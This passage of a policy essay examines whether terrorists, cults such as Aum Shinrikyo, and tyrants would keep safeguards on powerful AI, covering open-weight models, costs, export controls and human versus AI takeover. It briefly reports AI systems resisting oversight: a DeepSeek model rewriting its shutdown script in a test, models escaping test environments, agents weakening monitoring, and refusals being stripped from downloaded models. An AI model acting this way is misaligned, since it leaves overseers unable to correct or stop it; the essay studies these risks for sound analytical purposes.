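A sceptic can reasonably object that people who talk about mass killing may never attempt it. Many people write hateful things online, but almost none of them attack anybody. Most mass murderers want to kill particular people, such as classmates, colleagues or members of another religion, rather than everybody. Most doomsday groups are peaceful or harm only their own members. In 1997, for example, 39 members of the Heaven's Gate cult in California killed themselves and nobody else.

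Airline pilots offer a rough check, because they have long had the power to kill hundreds of people. In 2015 Andreas Lubitz, a Germanwings co-pilot, locked his captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain, killing himself and 149 others. Investigators have blamed a handful of airliner crashes since 1980 on deliberate acts by pilots, and several hundred thousand people have held the job. That rate is low, but far higher than one in ten million. But most of these pilots seem to have wanted to die, and there is no reason to think they would all have pressed Torres's button.

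Another objection is that people with the ability to carry out such an attack tend to be less likely to want to. Someone who has spent ten years learning microbiology usually has a career and colleagues to lose. This protection sometimes fails. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an American army laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, although a review by the National Academy of Sciences found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. The protection is probably real, but it is the part of the argument that AI threatens most directly. If a model can supply the knowledge, a person who wants to kill millions no longer has to spend ten years among people who might change his mind or notice something wrong.

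The number of people who would destroy civilisation if they could, which Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", is not fixed. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, replying to Bostrom, proposes to reduce it by deradicalising people. To succeed, such a programme would have to reach loners who belong to no group, and they are the hardest to find.

### Whether they would want any safeguards

Someone who counts deaths as a gain would remove safeguards that protect the public, even if those safeguards were free.

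Whether a terrorist or cult leader would want safeguards that keep an AI under his control depends on how he plans to use it. If he wants a model to help him make a weapon, he needs correct answers, so he has the same reason to test it as any other customer. If he wants to release an AI agent with the goal of killing people, he would do some testing beforehand to check that it pursues that goal rather than another. He would then remove every means of stopping the agent, since the police might find an off switch and use it.

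Someone who wanted to destroy humanity, and believed that any uncontrolled AI would do so, might not bother to test one. He would run a large risk of failing, because an AI that ignored his wishes might do nothing harmful. Somebody might also build an uncontrolled AI without wanting anyone to die. In 2023 an anonymous user turned a language model into an agent called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. It looked up nuclear weapons, tried to recruit other AI systems and posted on Twitter. The user may well have meant it as a joke. The model was far too weak to do any damage, but the episode suggests that Bostrom was right to include people who only want to see what happens.

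People who act alone are harder to classify than groups. Ted Kaczynski, who killed three people with letter bombs between 1978 and 1995, wanted industrial society to collapse. Others want fame, revenge or a race war, and many have several inconsistent motives. They also answer to nobody and may not expect to be alive the next day, whereas a terrorist leader has to think about his followers and his family's neighbours.

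People acting alone have usually lacked the means to kill on a large scale, because weapons of mass destruction take money and several kinds of expertise. A capable AI could do the work of accomplices. It would also remove the risk that an accomplice would back out or tell someone, just as it could for a ruler who replaced his officials with AI.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo came closer than any other private group to having both the motive and the means for mass killing. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, started a yoga school in Tokyo in 1984 and turned it into a religion that Japan officially recognised in 1989. He predicted an Armageddon that his followers would survive to build a new society. Members had already committed several murders when 25 of them, including Asahara, stood for parliament in 1990. All lost badly, and Aum began trying to make biological weapons the same year.

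Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan and more in Russia. It took over the property of people who joined its communes, and it ran businesses, including a chain of computer shops. Estimates of its wealth go as high as $1 billion. It also recruited scientists and doctors from good universities, among them an organic chemist, a virologist and a heart surgeon.

The most detailed account of Aum's weapons programmes is *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), by Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed former members, including some on death row. The biological programme failed completely. Aum tried several times to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in and around Tokyo, and apparently killed nobody. In one case it used a harmless strain of anthrax. A member who fell into a tank where the cult was trying to grow the botulinum bacterium nearly drowned but did not become ill, which suggests that the tank contained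 little or no active toxin.

Aum's chemical programme was more successful. In June 1994 Aum released the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto, where judges were about to rule on a land dispute involving the group. Seven people died soon afterwards and hundreds fell ill. On 20 March 1995 five members released sarin on Tokyo subway trains, killing 13 people, by the usual count, and injuring about 5,800.

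Aum was careless about its own members' safety. In 1993 an attempt to poison the leader of a rival religious movement nearly killed Aum's security chief instead. In the summer of 1994 leaks at its sarin factory made workers ill, and neighbours complained about the smell. Danzig and colleagues found that repeated accidents did not deter the cult.

Leaks from Aum's sarin factory helped to ruin its plans. The police found chemical traces near the factory, and a newspaper reported them on 1 January 1995. Aum then destroyed its stock of sarin and hid the equipment. When Asahara learned in March that the police were about to raid the cult, he ordered the subway attack to disrupt them, and his chemists had to make a new batch in a hurry. The sarin was impure and the attackers spread it crudely, which kept the death toll far lower than it might have been. The police raided the cult anyway two days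 after the attack. A group that had taken more care to prevent leaks might have kept its factory and its stock.

Secrecy hurt Aum too. Asahara gave the most important jobs to people he trusted, and outside experts could not check their work. Danzig and colleagues conclude that the cult's strict hierarchy made it easy to start and fund the programmes, but distorted how members developed the weapons and judged their results. Dictators have the same problem when bad news does not reach them. Five days before the subway attack, the cult left briefcases in a Tokyo station to spray botulinum toxin, but this attack failed. According to some accounts, a member with doubts had left out the toxin.

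Danzig and colleagues warn that reckless groups can still be dangerous, even if their recklessness has made them fail before. They compare the threat to Russian roulette, in which several harmless turns do not make the next one safe. Aum failed with biological weapons for years while it was getting better at chemical ones, so its failures up to 1993 were a poor guide to the danger it posed by 1995.

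It is also unclear how much AI would have helped Aum. Some of its mistakes came from gaps in knowledge that a capable model might have filled. Others came from poor practical skills, haste and a leader nobody dared to contradict. Asahara might have learned from an AI model that his anthrax was useless, but he might also have dismissed its advice as he dismissed other people's.

Aum is weaker evidence about people who want everyone, including themselves, to die. Asahara expected his followers to inherit the earth after Armageddon, and the subway attack was partly an attempt to save his organisation from the police. The cult kept antidotes and used protective equipment, though not very well. It would probably have wanted a powerful AI to obey Asahara, but done a poor job of ensuring that it did.

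### The cost of a leading model

Even the richest violent groups could not pay for a leading AI model. The International Centre for the Study of Radicalisation in London estimated that the Islamic State took in at most about $1.9 billion in 2014, when it was at its strongest. According to *Our latest work*, by the research group Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, up from $433 million in all of 2023. The Islamic State's 2014 income would have covered less than three weeks of spending at the 2026 rate.

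Most of that spending goes on serving customers and on research, so a group that wanted only one model would need less. But it would also need skilled engineers and many advanced chips, and it would have to hide them. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and uses about as much electricity as a large city. Aum hid a chemical factory for a while in a village near Mount Fuji, but it could not have hidden a data centre of this size.

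A government might give a group an AI model or let it use one, much as Iran has supplied Hezbollah with rockets for decades. The government would then choose the safeguards, and it would want some assurance that the group would not turn the system against it. A group could also try to steal a closed model, but AI companies guard their best models carefully. Most groups would find it much easier to download an open model.

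### Downloading a model instead of training one

Users can remove an open-weight model's refusals. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) mentions this as a drawback of models that people can usefully adapt to their own needs. A downloaded model also comes without the filters that a company can run on its own servers to check inputs and outputs.

A terrorist group that downloads a model gets the benefit of the developer's work on obedience, because a model trained to follow instructions still follows them on someone else's computer. An operator who trains a model from scratch has to build control safeguards, but one who downloads a model gets some of them already built in and would have to make an effort to remove them. A terrorist group would therefore probably end up with a fairly obedient model that refused nothing, even if the group had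 never thought about safety.

The model might still be less controllable than the one the developer's own customers use. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a test by Concordia AI in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12% of the time with the provider's filters on and 40% of the time with them off. Anyone who downloads the model gets it without those filters. This was an artificial test of one model, but it means that a violent group could lack a control safeguard simply because the download didn't include it. Retraining the model to remove its refusals might make it even less obedient, as the experiments on emergent misalignment suggest.

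The danger from these groups depends on how capable downloadable, or open-weight, models are. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones on Epoch AI's index of ability, which combines many tests. The gap was 8 points, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The average lag was about three months in October 2025, so open models have not been catching up overall. They are further behind at cyberattacks, by six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

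Public benchmarks may overstate the abilities of open models, because developers can train on the questions or on similar ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compared results on 17 benchmarks and estimated that open models lag closed ones by four to six months on public benchmarks but by eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions are unpublished. The private benchmarks are more relevant to a planned attack, because the attacker needs a model that can solve problems that were not in its training data.

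A few months is not much protection. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six versions of it before users received the updates. Each attack cost about $1,000. A terrorist may be less skilled than Epoch's researchers at getting good work out of a model, but could afford that price.

The largest open models need expensive servers, which most people would have to rent from a company that might ask how they will be used. Smaller open models don't need these servers. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models able to run on a single consumer graphics card were at most a year behind the most advanced models. If this was still true at the end of 2026, someone with a good gaming computer could privately run a model about as capable as the best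 ones of late 2025.

### Falling costs and who gains from them

AI of a given quality is also getting cheaper quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. If prices keep falling 13-fold a year, AI work that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 next year and $6,000 the year after.

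The estimate comes from five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, on which the price fell by about 47% every quarter (Roodman 2026, *The plunging price of thought*, full report). Unlike these tests, planning an attack has no clear right answers, so the price of useful help to a terrorist may have fallen more slowly. The figure covers the price of using a model, not of training one. Many of the cheapest models are also closed, so their users are subject to the provider's refusals and monitoring.

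Training a model to a given standard gets cheaper too. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* gives the example of GPT-3, which took at least $4.6 million in computing power to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic said it could train a model that matched GPT-3 for a tenth of that. A terrorist group could probably afford to train such a model from scratch by now, but would have little use for it.

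In their 2023 paper, Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown separate two effects of this progress. The "access effect" lets more people reach a given level of performance. The "performance effect" lets everyone reach a higher level for the same money. The biggest spenders benefit from the performance effect as much as anybody, so they stay ahead while others reach their earlier level. Dangerous abilities should therefore appear first in the models of a few large companies, which gives those companies and their governments some time to prepare before the abilities spread.

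When a company publishes a model's weights, it shortens that time because nobody else has to pay for the training. With the four-month lag on Epoch's index, defenders would have about that long between the first appearance of a dangerous ability and the day anyone could download it. That may be enough time to fix a flaw in a browser, but not to develop and test a vaccine for a new disease and make enough for everyone.

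Having the most capable model may also matter less to a terrorist than to a government or a company. A company wants a better model than its rivals have, but someone who wants to release a disease needs only a model good enough to help him, even if Anthropic has a better one. Pilz, Heim and Brown hope that leading developers will use their more capable models to build defences, which seems promising for computer security. But they acknowledge that in some fields, such as biotechnology, attackers may have a large advantage even against defenders with better models.

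### How violent people have used AI so far

Most known terrorist use of AI has been more ordinary. In its 2025 report on terrorism in the European Union, the police agency Europol described extremists using generative AI mainly to produce and spread propaganda. UN experts who monitor the Islamic State and al-Qaeda have described groups experimenting with AI to make videos, translate messages and find recruits. These uses save time and may attract more followers, but they do not give a small group the power of an army.

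In 2023 a technical support group of Islamic State sympathisers circulated a guide to using generative AI securely. The group was worried about surveillance rather than losing control of the AI, which makes sense for people who use chatbots made by others.

Two attacks in the United States in 2025 involved research with chatbots. On 1 January, an American soldier, Matthew Livelsberger, shot himself in a vehicle packed with explosive material outside a Las Vegas hotel. The vehicle blew up and slightly injured seven people. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him information already available on the internet and had warned him against harmful or illegal activities. The FBI said the case appeared to be a suicide.

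On 17 May Guy Edward Bartkus set off a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. He believed that nobody should be born without having agreed to it, and he called himself a "pro-mortalist". His views were quite close to those of the people in Torres's survey who want to end suffering by ending life. According to court documents, he had used an AI chat program to research explosives.

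Bartkus is a very clear example of the apocalyptic residual, and he used AI to prepare an attack that killed only him. His case therefore supports both sides of the argument about rarity, since it shows that such people exist and will use AI if they have it, but that they may still be incompetent. It is unclear how much the chatbot helped him, because books and websites also describe explosives and an accomplice supplied him with chemicals.

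Investigators usually learn about AI use from the phones and computers of people who have already attacked or been arrested. They therefore miss people who gave up after a chatbot refused to help them, so the safeguards in commercial models may have prevented attacks that nobody will hear about. They also miss people who ran a downloaded model at home and wiped the disk. Livelsberger and Bartkus seem not to have needed to remove a safeguard, because they asked for information that was not closely guarded. Someone who wanted to kill thousands would have needed more closely guarded information.

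### Whether the best Chinese models will stay downloadable

Chinese companies publish the leading open-weight models, so a change of policy in China could close this route, at least for new models. The large models that Meta used to publish would not be an adequate replacement, because the best Chinese models are much more capable.

Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*, thinks the most powerful Chinese models are unlikely to remain free to download. In July 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had discussed limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, partly to prevent misuse such as software that writes and modifies its own malicious code. The draft was open for public comment until 15 November. It exempts technology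 already in the public domain and promises simpler licences for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

Companies have commercial reasons to stop giving models away. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* explains that Alibaba and Zhipu have kept some new models closed because the companies need to make money. Keeping those models closed would keep them from terrorists just as well as a safety policy would, but only while doing so was profitable.

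DeepSeek is the clearest case of a company that restricts releases for safety reasons. On 3 December 2026 it published a policy that treats hosting a model on its own servers and offering it for download as separate decisions. Before releasing any weights, it will test the model without the filters it uses on its servers for four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to ChinaTechNews, the policy has three levels. DeepSeek can release a model under normal procedures if it is weaker than the best open-weight model in a given area. A model that matches or beats the best open model needs extra precautions and the approval of an ethics committee. If a model reaches the level of the best closed models in any of the four areas, DeepSeek will publish it only if an analysis shows a margin of safety below certain "red lines".

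This is both a public safeguard and a control safeguard, and it comes from a company in a one-party state whose laws don't require it. But Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* ("DeepSeek issues AI risk policy; strongest models face stricter review before open release"), notes that it is unclear whether companies will keep such promises when they conflict with commercial interests. Most of the committee's members come from DeepSeek's teams.

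The lowest level also has a weakness, because it depends on what other companies have already released. If a less careful developer published a model that could help make a biological weapon, DeepSeek could then publish anything slightly weaker under its normal procedures. This is partly reasonable, since a second dangerous model adds less danger than the first. But it means that the least careful company could lower the standard for the rest, much as the most reckless player does in Polborn's model.

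Others doubt that China is closing its models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that people have predicted this since January 2025, yet the open releases have continued. In July Xi called for both more open source and secure, controllable AI, and Webster thinks the government has not decided how to balance the two. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) takes the October proposal as a sign that Beijing can shut off the supply of open models, not that it is doing so.

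Even if companies stopped publishing models entirely, nobody could recall those already released, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3, and copies would keep circulating. These models would fall further behind the frontier each month, and defenders would have more time to prepare for what they can do. But the models would still be as capable as on the day they came out, and cheaper to run.

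## Whether an uncontrolled AI is worse than one that obeys a tyrant

A ruler who removes only the safeguards that protect the public from a powerful AI may get a system that does whatever he tells it, but if he also neglects the safeguards that keep it under his control, it may obey nobody. The weak and strong versions of the argument about incentives involve these two different disasters, and people who study AI risk disagree about which is worse.

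Suppose a government uses an AI to protect the regime, and the AI escapes. It copies itself to computers abroad, ignores orders to stop, and acquires money and hardware. Engineers may be able to find and delete the copies if the AI is fairly weak. But if it is far more capable than people, it might kill everyone, including the ruler, because they are in its way, or leave them alive with no say in what it does.

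Now suppose the AI never disobeys. It reads every message, runs the police and commands robot soldiers. Most people go on living, and the ruler's favourites may live well. But he can persecute anyone he likes, and no voters, generals or crowds can remove him. If his AI is much better than other countries' AIs, their armies can't remove him either.

### Dr. Evil and Dr. Amoral

When OpenAI's founders announced the organisation in 2015, they promised to share its work with everyone. The journalist Steven Levy asked them whether this would help a "Dr. Evil" who wanted to misuse AI. Sam Altman, a co-chair, replied that most people are good and that their many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor.

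In *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that if Dr. Evil used a superintelligent AI, the correct response would be to "cry tears of joy and declare victory". He thought it so unlikely that anybody would have usable control of the first superintelligence that he was prepared to accept Dr. Evil having that control.

Alexander was more afraid of "Dr. Amoral", who doesn't want to hurt anyone but doesn't worry about safety and just wants to finish first. The rival "Dr. Good" tests an AI until confident in it. Dr. Amoral has less work to do, so would win a fair race. If Dr. Good also published the research, Dr. Amoral could download it and switch the system on while Dr. Good was still testing.

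Alexander had two reasons for this ranking. He thought AI might go from the intelligence of a cow to far beyond that of a human in about a month, leaving little time to test it. He also thought a very capable AI with a badly chosen goal might resist correction. Google can fix Google Maps when it tells people to drive off a cliff, but an AI more powerful than its makers might not let them fix it. He did think Dr. Evil would be a serious worry if an AI could quickly become stronger than the US military "while still remaining well-behaved".

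Since 2015, AI has improved over years rather than weeks, and developers have learned to train models that mostly follow instructions. A government can already use such models for surveillance and censorship, so Dr. Evil is a more realistic worry than he was when Alexander wrote. But control is still imperfect. Models have broken out of test environments, and some of OpenAI's agents weakened the company's own monitoring. Control methods that work fairly well on these models may also fail on a superintelligence, the kind of system Alexander had in mind.

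One person can also be both Dr. Evil and Dr. Amoral. Aum Shinrikyo's leaders, for example, wanted to kill a great many people and were careless enough to poison their own workers.

### Obedient AI in fanatical hands

David Althaus and colleagues (2026) argue in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* that the worst futures may come from AI that works exactly as its operator intends. They use "ideological fanaticism" to mean absolute certainty, a division of humanity into good and evil camps, and a willingness to use any means. An intent-aligned AI would carry out a fanatic's wishes as faithfully as anyone else's.

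The argument that an AI obeying a tyrant could be worse than an uncontrolled one depends on what fanatics want. An escaped AI might kill people because it needed their land or electricity, but it would have no obvious reason to torture them. A merely greedy dictator might stop hurting people once nobody could threaten him. A fanatic who believes his enemies deserve to suffer could continue after he had won, and a very capable AI might let him do so with little effort and on an enormous scale.

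Some researchers hope to avoid this by building AI that does what its user would want after learning more and thinking harder. Althaus and colleagues doubt that this would help, because a fanatic who imagines a better version of himself may picture someone more devout and less willing to compromise. He may also see new evidence against his beliefs as a temptation he must resist.

They acknowledge that fanatics start from a weak position. Among authoritarian states, they consider only Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan clearly fanatical, and these together have about 2% of the world's people and 0.5% of its economic output. They describe China's government as authoritarian but pragmatic, and far from truly fanatical. The argument therefore applies less well to the governments most likely to have advanced AI, although a fanatic could come to power in one of them or steal its AI.

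### Counting atrocities since 1800

To support their argument, Althaus and colleagues listed 116 events since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people, and judged fanaticism a major cause of eight of the ten worst. Those eight include the Holocaust, the killings under Stalin and Mao, and the Taiping Rebellion, a Chinese civil war begun by a self-proclaimed messiah. The two exceptions are the First World War, which they attributed mainly to competition between states, and King Leopold II's rule in the Congo, which they attributed mainly to greed.

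They then classified the events that each killed more than 500,000 people, which together account for 253 million deaths. Totalitarian regimes were responsible for 60% of these deaths, authoritarian ones for 30% and democracies for less than 3%. Fanatical actors of all kinds were responsible for 69%.

These results depend partly on how the researchers, who say they are not historians, grouped the events. They split the Second World War into three entries, which affects the count of eight out of ten but not the percentages. They also note that adjusting for world population would probably bring the Napoleonic Wars into the top ten and reduce the count to seven.

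A more important choice was to count only intentional killing where the records allowed it. This excludes about 30 million deaths in the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward, and 25 to 30 million in famines in British India. A rough calculation shows what happens to the percentages if these deaths are put back, with Britain counted as a democracy even though its Indian subjects could not vote it out:

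| Deaths included | Totalitarian regimes' share | Democracies' share |
|---|---|---|
| Althaus and colleagues' figures | 60% | Under 3% |
| Plus the Great Leap Forward | 65% | Under 3% |
| Plus the famines in British India as well | 59% | About 10% |

The finding about totalitarian regimes hardly changes, but democracies look considerably worse.

Althaus and colleagues left out the famines because they wanted to measure what rulers intend, which they expect to matter more as technology gives people greater control over the world. This is reasonable for their purpose, but figures that leave out most deaths from error cannot show that a tyrant's cruelty is more dangerous than his carelessness. The Great Leap Forward killed millions through false theories of farming that the government imposed on the whole country. A ruler who builds AI without control safeguards might also cause a disaster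 through error.

Rulers who relied on followers to carry out their orders have killed tens of millions of people. Some of those followers refused or worked slowly, so a ruler with obedient machines might be able to kill more. There is no comparable death toll for uncontrolled AI, because no AI has yet escaped and killed anyone.

### Violence by liberal states

Althaus and colleagues recommend liberal democracy as a defence against fanaticism. One reader, an Indonesian doctoral student in sociology, objected that confident people who consider themselves rational and benevolent can also be dangerous. In 1965 and 1966, the Indonesian army and its allies killed between 500,000 and a million people in a purge of communists, with encouragement and intelligence from the United States and other Western powers.

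One of the essay's authors agreed that the American role was horrible, but blamed it on a fanatical anti-communism that betrayed liberal principles. Another reader pointed out that communists excuse their own governments' crimes in much the same way. The author replied that American officials had to hide their actions from Congress and the public, whereas Leninist parties openly set out to concentrate all power in their own hands.

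Elections, courts and a free press make it easier to expose and stop such crimes, but they did little for the Indonesian victims, who had no vote in American elections. Calling American anti-communism fanatical also makes the theory harder to test, because almost any ideological massacre could then count as evidence for it.

Another commenter argued that great inequality of power causes more harm than ideology, citing the Mongol conquests, in which the Mongols did not need to think their enemies evil to kill them. The reply was that the United States was overwhelmingly powerful after the Cold War, yet wars between states were relatively rare, so the values of the powerful matter more. But even then, the United States faced other nuclear powers and held regular elections. A ruler whom nobody could remove would have neither restraint and might do terrible things without being a fanatic.

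### What people say about eternal punishment

Althaus and colleagues surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia to find out how common extreme wishes for punishment are. They analysed only the 1,084 who passed attention checks, said they had answered honestly and gave reasonably consistent answers. For example, they dropped people whose estimates of the share of humans who deserve extreme happiness and the share who deserve endless pain added up to more than 110%.

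One statement was that if hell did not exist, we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. The researchers counted a person's answers as concerning only if the person agreed with this, separately chose "forever" as the right length of unbearable pain for the most evil people, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserved it. Between 11% and 14% of respondents in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan met all three conditions, as did 19% to 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

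The strict definition was sensible, because answers to single questions were unreliable. In Pakistan, 51% agreed with the statement about hell, but only 25% also chose "forever", and only 10.5% met all three conditions. Just 13% of the Pakistani sample had passed the checks. The final sample averaged about 180 people per country, so even with random sampling, a result of 12% would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. The sampling was not random, because participants came through online survey companies.

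Some respondents may only have wanted to condemn evil people as strongly as the survey allowed. Althaus and colleagues accept this, but reply that a powerful AI could make acting on a wish almost as easy as ticking a box. Their reply is a fair reason not to dismiss the answers. Still, a ruler would know that his order was real, and he could see the results and stop.

The survey's respondents were also members of the public, not rulers. Support for creating hell correlated at 0.25 with a measure of sadism and at 0.26 to 0.37 with several questions about fanaticism, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. If sadists and fanatics are more likely than other people to seize power, the wish may be more common among dictators, but these correlations are too weak to show how much more common. The survey makes it hard to assume that no ruler would want to create hell, but it doesn't provide a usable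 estimate of how many would.

### How long a tyrant's power could last

An obedient AI would do much more harm if it kept a tyrant in power for a thousand years than for ten. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether totalitarianism is bound to be brief or whether the world was lucky. He estimated that twentieth-century totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians, but the worst periods were short. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and life in China became more normal after Mao died.

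Caplan's explanation, which he summarised on Econlib (2005), is that these regimes have trouble with succession. A regime lasts only if its next leaders believe in it as firmly as the last ones did. It could protect their faith by cutting them off from the outside world, but it would then fall dangerously far behind its rivals. If it lets them see how other countries live, they may stop believing in it. He therefore feared any technology that would help solve the succession problem, and any movement towards a world government, which would have no rivals to fall behind.

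Bryan Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He acknowledged on Econlib (2008) that this involved guesswork.

AI might solve both parts of Caplan's problem. Althaus and colleagues suggest it could greatly extend a dictator's life or run a copy of his brain on a computer. More simply, he could order an AI to keep enforcing his instructions after he died. If AI also did the country's scientific research, the regime could isolate its future leaders without falling behind.

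*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the main objection, which is that past totalitarian regimes succumbed to outside forces, internal resistance or a gradual change in values. This is slightly too strong, because North Korea's regime has survived since 1948. The overview adds that surveillance, autonomous weapons and other new technology may remove these obstacles to lasting totalitarian rule, but it also considers such rule less likely than some other global catastrophes. Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, similarly rates the spread of a permanent totalitarian state as moderately to highly severe but of low plausibility, though he says his scores come from intuition rather than rigorous evidence.

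A permanent tyranny would also need its AI to stay obedient the whole time. If a ruler had a 1% chance each year of losing control of it, he would have a 37% chance of keeping control for a century and about one chance in 23,000 of keeping it for a thousand years. For an even chance of lasting a thousand years, he would need to cut the yearly risk to about 0.07%. The risk might fall over time as his engineers improved the system. But he would still need extremely good control safeguards, and if he neglected them, he would be more likely to lose control of his AI than to rule forever.

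### Takeover by a person or by an AI

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson, who studies AI-enabled coups, leaned towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. He called the piece a rough research note and was not very confident in this view.

Many people who fear uncontrolled AI assume instead that a superhuman AI would probably want a world about as bad as an empty universe. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* describes this view as part of the case it examines. The argument is that human values are complicated, so even goals that resemble them could lead to a future with almost nothing in it that people care about.

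Davidson finds this too pessimistic. Today's models seem kinder and more patient than most people, because developers reward them for behaving that way, whereas evolution often favored selfishness in humans. An AI that seized power would have ignored part of its training, but perhaps only the part that taught it to accept human control. It might still care about human welfare and have taken over to promote it.

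A person who seized control of the world would probably be unusually ruthless and self-obsessed, and he might enjoy cruelty or want revenge. Davidson also expects that a human ruler would be more likely than a very capable AI to make enormous mistakes.

He gives reasons for doubt on both sides. Future models may get most of their training from automated tasks that reward finishing work quickly rather than being kind. If one of them took over, it might do something efficient and pointless with the world. A human dictator might behave better once he had nobody left to fear. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that several people there had already considered the question and concluded that human takeover was probably better.

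Davidson's optimism about AI also depends on who trained it. A tyrant might reward his system for finding and punishing enemies, and experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that training on harmful examples can make a model behave badly in other ways too. If that system escaped, it might keep some of the tyrant's values. Althaus and colleagues mention the possibility of a superintelligent AI that is fanatical and outside anyone's control, which would combine the worst features of both disasters.

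### Beliefs that change the ranking

Much of the disagreement comes down to beliefs about control, reversibility and values:

| Belief about | An uncontrolled AI looks worse if | An obedient AI looks worse if |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Hardly anyone could control a very capable AI | Reliable control becomes cheap and common |
| Reversibility | Tyrants eventually die or fall, but nobody could undo an AI takeover | AI could keep a tyrant or his instructions in power indefinitely |
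| Values | An escaped AI would want nothing that people value, while most tyrants want living subjects | An escaped AI might keep some decent values, while some tyrants want their enemies to suffer |

Beliefs about control affect how likely each disaster is rather than how bad it would be. Alexander and Althaus et al. could therefore both be right, if an AI escaping control is the more likely disaster and an AI that obeys a fanatic is the worst possible one.

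The other beliefs affect how bad each disaster would be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good future is worth 100, human extinction 0, a permanent but bearable tyranny 20, and a tyranny that tortures people forever −500. If a ruler with an obedient AI has a 5% chance of creating the torturing tyranny and otherwise creates the bearable one, his permanent rule is worth −6 on average, slightly worse than extinction. But if there is a 50% chance that his rule ends early and the world recovers fully, the average rises to 47. That is much better than extinction, but slightly worse than an escaped AI that treats people well enough for its world to be worth 50.

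The small chance of endless torture accounts for most of the result. Without it, even the permanent tyranny would be worth 20. So it matters a great deal whether any ruler would really want what some survey respondents said they wanted.

People can also disagree about how bad extinction would be. Someone who cares only about people alive today might consider it far worse than a bearable tyranny, since everyone would die. The philosopher Toby Ord, who also cares about the long-term future, counts a dystopia from which humanity could never recover as an existential catastrophe, even if most people survive. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* draws on his book *The Precipice*.

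These beliefs also affect what outsiders should want when a tyrant's engineers test his AI. If escape would be worse, his neighbours should hope the tests succeed, and might even want to help. If permanent tyranny would be worse, they have a reason to keep the best methods of control away from him, although that would make his AI more likely to escape.

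## Measures that could change the incentives

Other people can change what a ruler or a terrorist group gains by leaving out safeguards. They can make powerful AI harder to get, make safeguards less of a burden, make the consequences of carelessness worse for whoever is responsible, or build limits into the AI that its operator cannot easily remove. Most of these measures work on only some actors, and a few interfere with each other.

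### Keeping powerful AI out of reach

If an actor cannot get powerful AI, its attitude to safeguards doesn't matter. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI co-founder Alexandr Wang, recommends three ways of denying access. Governments would track advanced chips and stop smuggling. Developers would protect their models' weights, the trained parameters, from theft. AI companies would detect and block malicious users, much as firms that make DNA to order screen orders for known pathogens. The paper aims these measures at terrorists and small pariah states, and relies on other means to restrain great powers.

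The American attempt to keep advanced chips from China shows why. The United States has restricted these sales since 2022, but the industry analysts Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power in total still ended up there. At about 1.5 kilowatts for each chip and its cooling, that would be roughly a million chips. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of diversion and pointed out that one of the company's systems weighs nearly two tonnes. But on 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling the chips, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026).

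Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad that they could not legally buy, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. A US rule that took effect on 19 November treats remote access to powerful AI chips as an export. Companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

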